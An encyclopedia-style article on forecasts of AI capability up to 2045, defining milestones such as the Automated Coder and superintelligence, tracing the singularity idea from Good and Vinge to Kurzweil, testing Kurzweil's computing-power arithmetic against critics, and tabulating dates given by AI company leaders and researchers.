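# Forecasts of generative AI capability to 2045 and the question of an AI singularity

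## What is being forecast, and what "the singularity" means

Forecasts of generative AI attach dates to things that AI systems cannot yet do, or cannot yet do reliably, such as writing all of a company's software, running a research programme, or doing any job a person can do. Some forecasters expect the later milestones to follow within a few years of the earlier ones, because AI that can do AI research could help build better AI faster. Others expect decades in between. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review of the field (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), attributes part of this disagreement to people using one name for different events. The rest is real disagreement about the same events. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

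### Generative AI in late 2026

Generative AI produces text, code, images, sound or video using a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers show the network a very large number of examples and adjust the numbers until it predicts them well. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next fragment of a text from the fragments before it. Developers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers and partly on problems whose solutions a computer can check, which turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and works through problems in steps. An agent is such a model with tools (a browser, a command line, a folder of files) that acts, checks the result and acts again. Most forecasts concern agents, since most jobs consist of long chains of actions. Writers often use "generative AI", "foundation model" and "frontier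 AI" interchangeably, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* documents.

The strongest agents already do a good deal of office work. OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists filling out forms, updating customer records, analysing scientific data, and installing and testing software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, the model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, while an earlier OpenAI model scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that when one of the company's engineers asked it to design an operating system, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the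 New Bazooka* reports that it also solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

Reliability lags behind these peaks. In a test of finding the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Mowshowitz, reviewing the same model in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that it solves extremely hard problems but misjudges what the user wanted. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, calls this unevenness "jagged" in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Fable 5.2 turned his small USB keyboard into a game console on the first try, without public instructions, yet he still found parts of many tasks where it falls well behind people. He writes that these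 gaps are harder to describe because they no longer consist of simple errors.

### The milestones

Two groups supply most of the exact wording that forecasters use. The AI Futures Project is a small organisation that models the automation of AI research; its definitions come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and from an update of August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). The survey terms come from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, who questioned 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. In rough order of difficulty, the milestones are these:

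| Milestone | Reached when | Work covered |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | software at an AI company |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | a company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | AI research |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work (wordings differ) | most cognitive work |
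| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | virtually all cognitive work |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | all tasks, physical ones included |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | every occupation is fully automatable | all occupations |
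| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | virtually all cognitive work |

The Automated Coder test compares coding by AI alone with coding by people alone, so a company can pass it while its engineers still add a great deal. The AI Futures Project specifies a hypothetical in which a company today is given the AI and loses all its human coders. To pass, the company must progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI, while using no more than 5% of its computing power to run the AI that replaces them.

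An Automated Coder may lack research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. With coding automated, a company can quickly build any experiment it thinks of, but it may still need people to think of the right ones. A Superhuman AI Researcher can both code and match the research taste of the company's best researcher. Both milestones are narrow, but they matter greatly to forecasters because they concern the work of making AI.

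AGI concerns the world at large rather than just the AI company, and the term has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter uses the phrase "most economically valuable work", without specifying which tasks count or how many make "most". Another definition, described by Sarma and colleagues, scores models across ten domains of human cognition. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%, with long-term memory among the weak points. Mollick counts only intellectual tasks that a person can do on a computer, requires the level of most human experts, and concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. Two months before Mollick, OpenAI's Greg Brockman had said that AGI was here, as Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term, except as a loose label for a group of milestones.

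TED-AI is its more precise replacement. Such a system could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States if it had three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. Half of the country's AI computing power would only have to run enough copies to cover any tenth of those jobs at once.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a stricter standard still, because it covers physical tasks as well as desk work and requires the machine to be cheaper than the worker. Grace and colleagues told respondents to set aside tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same abbreviation for a much easier standard, machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Sarma and colleagues at one point attach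 the easier definition to the results of Grace's survey, which used the stricter one, so readers who see a date for HLMI need to check which definition the respondents were given.

Researchers expect full automation of labor almost 70 years later than HLMI, although in principle the two hardly differ. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. They suspect the wording of the questions, and also their order, because respondents considered particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, before giving a date for all occupations.

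The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional. It measures these gaps in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely people's abilities spread. If the best human at some task is four standard deviations above the median, a superintelligence is twelve above it. The table lists superintelligence last by convention, but its definition covers only cognitive work, unlike those of HLMI and FAOL. A superintelligence could therefore exist before any machine could wire a new house for what an electrician charges.

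Forecasters also divide the time until superintelligence into two periods. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. Its research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) distinguishes "timelines", the time until an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher, from "takeoff", the time from then until superintelligence. A person can expect short timelines and a slow takeoff, or long timelines and a fast takeoff.

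### Capability, deployment, transformation

A single milestone can have three dates. Sarma and colleagues separate when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when people use it widely in products and workflows. Its measurable effects on productivity, labor markets or the balance of power between states come later still. Computer scientists usually forecast when the capability will arrive, and economists forecast when it will affect the economy. Forecasts of "AGI by 2030" and "no major labor impact until 2045" can therefore both be right.

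The length of these gaps is disputed. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster than wiring. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. Companies can also restrict access to a capability. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse, and organisations must apply to use Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical work. A forecast of what AI "will be able to do" is normally about the earliest of the three dates, and readers can infer little from it alone about wages or growth.

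### Where the word "singularity" comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is no longer well behaved, for instance because it goes to infinity. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann applying the word to history in conversation. Von Neumann thought that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The remark survives only in Ulam's paraphrase, which doesn't mention thinking machines.

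The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; usually dated 1965) defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design machines better than people can, and those machines would design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century.

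Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his first use of the idea in print, but later writers cite *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). There he argued from the steady improvement of computer hardware that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. It might come through AI, large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biology. He reasoned that progress would speed up once such an intelligence was driving it, and that this progress would include the creation of still greater intelligence on a still shorter timescale.

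Vinge compared the change to the evolution of human thought. Natural selection tests an idea by letting animals live or die by it, whereas people can run the test in their heads, thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such tests much faster still would open a regime as foreign to humans as human life is to animals, a point "where our models must be discarded". He thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He also thought Good had seen the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be a tool for humans. Vinge acknowledged that he might be wrong. If engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, performance would level off, leaving the world with very powerful computers but no superhuman intelligence.

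The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the word its most popular meaning and its best-known date, 2045. He describes the singularity as a merger in which people multiply their intelligence by joining it with that of machines. This resembles Vinge's route through close links between people and computers more than Good's machine, which far surpasses human intelligence.

### Three claims under one name

Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, sorted these uses into three schools of thought. The first, whose main advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technological change accelerates because each advance helps to produce the next. In its strong form, it also holds that this change follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. The second, Vinge's, holds that people cannot predict what will happen once there are minds smarter than their own, just as a person could not know where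 a champion chess program will move without playing as well as the program does. The third, the intelligence explosion, which Good proposed and Yudkowsky himself defends, holds that smarter minds are better at making minds smarter, so each gain in intelligence helps to produce further gains.

The claims support one another in moderate form but contradict one another in strong form. Someone who extends the historical curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is making a prediction where Vinge holds that none is possible, and is assuming an unchanged pace where Good expects a break in the trend. Evidence for one claim can therefore count against another, and a smooth exponential trend is not evidence of an intelligence explosion.

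Researchers can observe rising capability because successive models score higher on the same tests. Forecasting an intelligence explosion requires a further assumption that AI-driven research will feed on itself strongly enough for each round of improvement to arrive sooner than the one before. This might not happen even if AI did all of the research, because ideas may become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them. Experiments also need chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a loop in which AI improves its own software, which has short delays, from loops that require better chip designs or new chip factories, which have longer ones. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, outcomes range from a takeoff of a few months to an explosion that stalls until the AI company gets more computing power.

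### How to read a forecast

Careful forecasters give probabilities. For example, a hypothetical forecaster named Ana might give the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2033 and 90% by 2060. Her median forecast is 2033, the year by which she thinks it is as likely as not to have arrived. Headline writers would shorten this to "Ana predicts 2033", which leaves out the even odds she gives to a later date. She would not be proved wrong if 2034 arrived without an Automated Coder.

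The range tells a reader more than the median does, because two people with the same median can disagree completely about whether to prepare for next year. Ana puts a 40% chance on the five years from 2028 to 2033, another 40% on the next twenty-seven years, and 10% on a date after 2060 or never. Most AI forecasts also stretch further toward late dates than early ones, because the event cannot come earlier than today but could come very late if present methods stall. The AI Futures Project adds that growth in computing power and research staff will probably slow over time, which spreads the remaining probability over more years. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, gave a real example in December 2025, with a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085.

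Many forecasts are also conditional. Suppose Ana gave her numbers on the assumption that no war or law slows AI development. She thinks there is a 30% chance of such a slowdown, and in that case only a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by 2033. Her overall probability for 2033 is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%, and her unconditional median is some years later. Such conditions are easily dropped when others quote a forecast. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption when forecasting HLMI, but not when forecasting full automation of labor. The AI Futures Project's forecasters found in 2026 that they had never agreed on whether their own forecasts were conditional. Since the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, they have given dates on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention.

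## Kurzweil's date of 2045 and the argument from growing computing power

Ray Kurzweil, now a principal researcher at Google, arrived at 2045 by extending a trend in the price of computing until it crossed a threshold he had chosen. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalls that he first collected such trends after coming to believe that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong. He built models to predict what technology would be available by the time a product was ready, and in the book he ran them forward forty years. He gave figures for many of the intervening years, and some can now be checked.

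### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil set out the theory behind the trend in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). His measure is price-performance, the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. He wrote in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* that engineers had needed ninety years to produce the first $1,000 computer that could execute a million instructions per second, but were now adding another million instructions per second to a $1,000 computer every day. He attributes this growth to feedback, in which engineers use existing computers to design new ones and each advance makes the next one easier.

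Kurzweil put this into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the 2005 book. Let V be the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge (V = c₁W) and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power (dW/dt = c₂V). Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so both quantities grow exponentially, doubling at fixed intervals. He then adds that the money and people devoted to computing also grow exponentially, which makes the solution a "double" exponential, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. He reports that the doubling time fell from three years early in the twentieth century to two years in the middle of it and one year by 2005.

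No single technology can sustain this growth in computing power. Each one starts slowly, improves fast and then levels off, but Kurzweil claims that engineers move to another before the overall trend suffers. They went from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and finally integrated circuits, the chips used today. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years, describes only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected a sixth technology, probably three-dimensional circuits made of carbon nanotubes, to take over when chips reached their limits.

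He also considered equations in which growth becomes infinite at a finite date, such as dW/dt = W², but rejected them because matter and energy are finite. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006), he compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that is hard to see past. His curve does not reach infinity in 2045, so he had to decide how much computing would be enough for a singularity.

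### How the curve gives 2045

Kurzweil estimated that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to reproduce what each region of the human brain does. Reproducing every connection in detail would take 10¹⁹ (10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections per neuron × 10² signals per second × 10³ calculations per signal). He multiplied the lower figure by ten billion people to get 10²⁶ calculations per second for the human race.

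AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructed the remaining steps:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world by then spends $10¹² a year on computing, a billion times $1,000. Each year's new machines therefore add 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all living human brains.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶. The same spending now adds 10³⁵ a year, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

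Kurzweil places the singularity at the third step. He considered the early 2030s but decided that human capability would not yet have changed profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds no reason in the book for choosing a threshold of a billion, or for thinking that adding a human race's worth of computing every year would not already disrupt the world. On the same curve, a threshold of a million would have put the singularity at about 2041.

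In the appendix, Kurzweil fits a curve to twentieth-century machines and projects that $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in 2049. He uses that level of computing to date the singularity, which the main text puts in 2045. The four-year difference is small for a forecast of this length, but it shows that his method is less exact than the date 2045 suggests.

### What changed in 2024, and what he held in 2026

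In *The Singularity is Nearer*, the 2024 sequel, Kurzweil keeps both of his main dates, 2029 for human-level AI and around 2045 for the singularity, but he describes the singularity differently. In 2005 he calculated its date from the computing power of the whole world. In 2024 he defines it by what happens to people, who will extend their brains with "virtual neurons in the cloud" and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as expecting people to multiply their effective intelligence a billion-fold by 2045, but he now usually says a million-fold.

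The 2029 milestone has become harder. In 2005 it meant that a machine would pass a Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell the machine from a person. In an October 2024 interview, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, he described it as AI that equals or beats the best human at everything people do. The interviewer, entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, asked why the singularity should take another sixteen years after that. Kurzweil replied that AI still seems like somebody else, and that the singularity requires people to use it as directly as their own minds. He expects tiny robots in the brain to allow this in the 2030s. He also said that self-improving AI would not set off a sudden intelligence explosion, and predicted exponential growth instead. An AI that automated AI research next year would therefore not bring about the singularity he has in mind, though it would matter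 a great deal to Good's argument.

Kurzweil still held these dates in 2026. In April he told a San Francisco conference that AGI would arrive by 2029 at the latest, according to a Seoul newspaper report, *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려* (이, 2026). In September ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he stood by the 2029 date and still expected a million-fold gain in human intelligence by 2045. In 2025 he had called 2045 "a conservative estimate".

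### The growth rate that 2045 requires

A million-fold gain takes about twenty doublings. If AI reaches human level in 2029 and people are to gain a million-fold by 2045, those doublings must fit into 192 months, or one every 9.6 months. Kurzweil's own figures allow a comparison with past growth. In a March 2025 talk, he said price-performance had grown 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939. In his 2024 book, he writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. In a transcript held by the Computer History Museum (2013), he had also predicted a further billion-fold gain within 25 years.

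| Period | Gain | Months per doubling | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 to about 2024 | 75 quadrillion-fold, computing per dollar | 18 | past trend |
| 2005 to 2023 | 11,200-fold, computing per dollar | 16 | past trend |
| 25 years from 2013 | billion-fold, computing per dollar | 10 | forecast |
| 2029 to 2045 | million-fold, human intelligence | 9.6 | forecast |
| early 2030s to mid-2040s | billion-fold, computing per dollar | about 5 | forecast of 2005 |

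At sixteen months per doubling, there are only twelve doublings between 2029 and 2045, a gain of about 4,000-fold, and the gain doesn't reach a million-fold until the mid-2050s. Kurzweil points out that better software multiplies the gains from hardware. Software efficiency would have to double every two years to supply the missing factor of about 250, which is a reasonable assumption. Companies can also buy more machines, which is why the computing power used to train AI has grown much faster than price-performance. A million-fold increase in effective computation by 2045 is therefore plausible. It is much less clear that this would amount to a million-fold increase in intelligence, since nobody has a unit for measuring intelligence that way.

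The 2005 calculation has fared worse. To get from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about thirteen years, price-performance must double every five months, three times as fast as it has been. Kurzweil could expect this because he believed the doubling time was shrinking. In the 2024 book, however, he describes his graph of price-performance since 1939 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. This means the doubling time has been roughly constant, whereas in a double exponential it would shrink and the line would curve upward.

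Computing power per dollar is already behind Kurzweil's forecast. Computerwoche lists his prediction that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, the estimate for the brain, in 2020. Honigmann, reviewing the sequel in the Spectator, puts the current figure at about 48 billion per dollar, or roughly 5 × 10¹³ for $1,000, which is about a 200th of the forecast. Applying Kurzweil's 11,200-fold growth to Honigmann's 2005 figure of 12 million per dollar gives about a 75th. From either starting point, at sixteen months per doubling, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ calculations per second until the second half of the 2070s. Spending ten times as much on computing would bring total capacity to the threshold less than five years sooner.

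### Whether software follows hardware

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" for machine intelligence, and he expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. The resolution of brain scanners and the volume of brain data were both doubling every year, and he thought that working models followed soon after the data.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked this step in a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that developers of human-level AI would need to understand the brain in detail, copy one, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought that understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively, because researchers had barely begun. They expected a "complexity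 brake" to slow progress. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their comparison with a bird, that an engineer with a complete diagram of its anatomy still can't simulate its flight without knowing how the parts work together. The neuroscientist David Linden similarly objected to Kurzweil that data about the brain may grow exponentially while insight grows only steadily.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. In the longer version, reposted as *Kurzweil Responds* (Kurzweil, 2011), he added that he had written the book specifically to answer such criticisms, including that software was "stuck in the mud" and that the brain was too complicated. In the book, he argues that the brain's essential design may be compact. The genetic difference between chimpanzees and humans comes to a few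 hundred thousand bytes, and the principles of speech recognition fit on a few pages of formulas.

Neither side foresaw that developers would create the software by training large networks on text, code and images, without waiting for neuroscience. This is closest to Allen and Greaves's third route, building something from scratch. Kurzweil was right that a lack of brain science would not hold AI back for decades, but the yearly doubling of scanner resolution that he relied on had little to do with it. AI models now do expert work in several fields, although $1,000 still buys far less computing power than he estimated for the brain, because companies run the models on large shared machines that cost far more. This makes his date of 2029 more plausible but weakens the calculation behind it, since growth in the computing power that $1,000 buys evidently does not determine when software reaches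 a given level.

### Curves that flatten, and curves without a knee

Theodore Modis, who studies growth processes, objected that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential. A logistic curve looks exponential at first and then levels off. Modis argued that if Kurzweil had correctly identified the point where growth becomes dramatic, the quantity might grow only another hundredfold. Computing per dollar has grown by more than that since 2005. It has also exceeded the chip industry's plans from that time, which covered only about a hundredfold increase. Kurzweil accepts that physics sets a ceiling, but puts it trillions of times above what the singularity needs. Even if he is right, growth can stop well short of that ceiling if the next improvement costs more than anyone will pay. His remedy for a stalled technology, which is to replace it with a new one, has not been tested since 2005. The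 gains have come from better integrated circuits, which nanotubes have not replaced.

Kurzweil's second set of charts is weaker evidence than the price curve. He plots major events in the history of life and technology, finds the gaps between them shrinking, and infers that the rate of fundamental change doubles every decade. He concludes that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Calculations per second can be measured, but choosing which events are major takes judgement. People know the recent past in more detail, so they will list the personal computer and the web separately and give agriculture a single entry. A list made this way would show events becoming more frequent toward the present, whatever century its author lived in.

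A related problem is that an exponential curve has no "knee", a point where growth turns explosive. It grows by the same percentage throughout, and where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach the knee, and told his audience in March 2025 that "we're at the knee of the curve".

### Quiggin's economic objection

In *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), the economist John Quiggin asked what would happen to everything else if computing kept getting cheaper. He found most of Kurzweil's case unconvincing and took only the appeal to Moore's law seriously. He thought technology outside computing was advancing very slowly. His copy of Kurzweil's book, for example, had taken six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as a steamship would have needed in his great-grandfather's day.

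Quiggin saw two possible results of a thousand-fold gain in computing over twenty years. Computers might do much the same things as before at almost no cost, and so would add less and less to economic growth. Or digital technology might take over one industry after another, and each would start to improve as fast as computing. This had already happened in telecommunications, where the annual rate of progress jumped from 4 or 5 per cent to 70 per cent around 1990.

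The result depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, meaning how strongly purchases respond to price. Computing takes a growing share of the economy if a 1 per cent fall in price leads people to buy more than 1 per cent more, and a shrinking share if they buy less than 1 per cent more. Ordinary growth of about 3 per cent continues only if the elasticity stays very close to one, which Quiggin called a knife-edge. He suggested that it might stay there because, in weather forecasting and perhaps most other problems, steady improvement eventually requires exponentially more computation, so even a collapse in price buys only steady progress. He was unconvinced that the singularity was near but would not rule it out, and thought that even a small chance of such rapid growth was worth planning for.

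*The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) republished the review on 19 October with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The comparison does not fit Kurzweil's forecast, because his date has stayed at 2045, which was forty years away in 2005 and is nineteen years away now. The economic argument has held up better. Quiggin introduced the review again that November in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), where he wrote that superintelligent agents, if they become a reality, would let AI take over the economy, or that AI may instead transform coding and mathematics and leave other fields largely unaffected. He found the second outcome a bit more plausible, but added that no one can tell for sure.

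### Brain interfaces and medicine

Besides computing power, Kurzweil's later definition requires a connection between brain and machine that doctors can put into healthy people. In October 2024, he cited two paralysed patients who could control a computer through a Neuralink implant. He expects that by the early 2030s people will not be able to tell whether a thought came from their brain or from AI, and that AI will enter the brain without surgery in the middle and late 2030s. Mediafax describes the proposed method, nanorobots that reach the brain through its capillaries, and notes that these are predictions rather than demonstrated capabilities. Linden doubts that the brain has room for such robots to move about.

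Cheaper chips do not shorten a safety trial in the same proportion. Kurzweil answers that AI will simulate biology and test billions of molecules, which should speed up the search for treatments. His own medical forecasts are a reason for caution about the rest. He recounts in his 2005 book that at a conference in 2003 James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, expected drugs within fifty years that would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil said five to ten years, and pointed to a gene that researchers had blocked in mice. No such drug was on sale ten years later, and the successful weight-loss drugs of the 2020s work largely by reducing appetite. He also recalls predicting in 2016 that from 2029 medicine would add a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. He now gives 2032 for that. The date matters to him personally, since he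 was born in 1948 and would be about 97 at the singularity.

He also advises Subsense, a brain-interface company, according to Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026). In the same article, the philosopher Susan Schneider says that after enough changes, the person who remains may no longer be the one who chose the enhancement, a doubt that would remain whenever the technology arrived. In 2026, several company leaders announced that the singularity had begun. Marcus checked that claim against several definitions, including Kurzweil's, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, and concluded that people had clearly not merged with AI.

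### Kurzweil's record

In 2010 Kurzweil graded his earlier predictions and scored himself 86 per cent. Such a score depends heavily on how the grader reads the wording. For example, Computerwoche lists his forecast that computers would be able to simulate the entire human brain by 2025. A generous grader would count this as correct because supercomputers had passed his estimate of the brain's capacity long before then, but a strict grader would require an actual simulation.

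Kurzweil's forecasts are easier to check when they give a number and a date. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He also expected $1,000 to buy the same capacity around 2020, but was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. He can reasonably claim credit for his forecast of human-level AI. By his account, most of the experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 thought it would take a hundred years, while he alone said 2029, a date that some in the field now consider too late. In *We Are the Borg*, a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, the science writer Kean accepts that many of the predictions could come true "someday" but objects to the insistence that the time is near. Kurzweil has made a bet on one of them, that a computer will pass a Turing test by 2029.

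## Dates given by company leaders and prominent researchers

Dates in the news are usually harder to check than Kurzweil's, whose calculation anyone can redo, because a company head or well-known researcher names a year in an interview without showing their reasoning. Readers have to judge the statement partly by what the speaker knows and stands to gain. Speakers also differ in which milestone they are predicting.

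| Who | When | Milestone | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Oct 2025 | "true automated AI researcher" | March 2028 | none (company goal) |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Feb 2026 | "country of geniuses in a data center" | by early 2036, probably much sooner | 90% |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | Oct 2026 | full recursive self-improvement | 2027 | none |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | second half of 2026 | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | none |
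| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | Sept 2026 | "minimal" AGI | by 2028 | 50% |
| Paul Christiano | Nov 2026 | superintelligence, if developers don't slow down | within a year | about 1 in 3 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | somewhat under 50% |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Nov 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 | none |
| Scott Alexander | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | by 2034 | 50% |
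| Gary Marcus | June 2026 | AGI in Hassabis's sense | not this decade | none |

### Company leaders

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). He expected AI systems to begin producing novel insights in 2026 and thought that robots might do real-world tasks in 2027. He called superintelligence close but gave no year. His "takeoff" is a weaker claim than METR's, since he meant only that existing tools were helping people to build better ones. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI rewriting its own code.

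OpenAI's dates are more specific. In a livestream that October, Altman set goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, cautioned against confusing the system with a human who researches AI. Pachocki also thought superintelligence could be less than a decade away, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*.

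In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, defined it, measured its own performance and published the result, and that its evidence was mostly about spending. The Random Archivist's *2027* repeats OpenAI's figure that by August agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. This figure shows that researchers hand agents a great deal of work, but it is little evidence of how good the results are.

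The milestone that Dario Amodei forecasts has become more demanding. In 2023 he thought that in two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated human over an hour's conversation. *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes this alongside a later statement, in which he expected AI comparable to a country of highly intelligent people, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. These are forecasts of different milestones, so the later dates don't mean that he postponed a forecast of "human-level AI". In February 2026, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he told Patel that he was 90% confident of the "country of geniuses" within ten years. He still expected it within a few years, perhaps even in 2026, and offered the ten-year figure as one he could defend without committing to anything faster. One of his remaining doubts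 was about work whose results are hard to verify, since training works best where a computer can check the answer.

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave recursive self-improvement a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2028, as listed in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy* (Shapira, 2026). In October he moved his most likely year from 2028 to 2027. He had worried that AI might become excellent at coding without learning which experiments were worth running, but results on TasteVal, a new test of that judgement, reassured him. The Random Archivist notes that models' efficiency with experimental computing power had been doubling about every three months on this test, but that the doubling time was 14.6 months on a stricter measure, the quality they reached on a fixed budget. The strength of TasteVal's support for an earlier date therefore depends heavily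 on which measure matters more.

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has changed his dates the most. In December 2025 he put AGI five to ten years away, and he repeated this at Davos in January. By the end of May he said 2030, give or take a year. Later in 2026 he said two to three years, adding, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) attributes part of his confidence to progress with agents. In less than a year, the near end of his range moved about two years earlier and the far end about six, so the main change is that he has largely stopped expecting a long delay.

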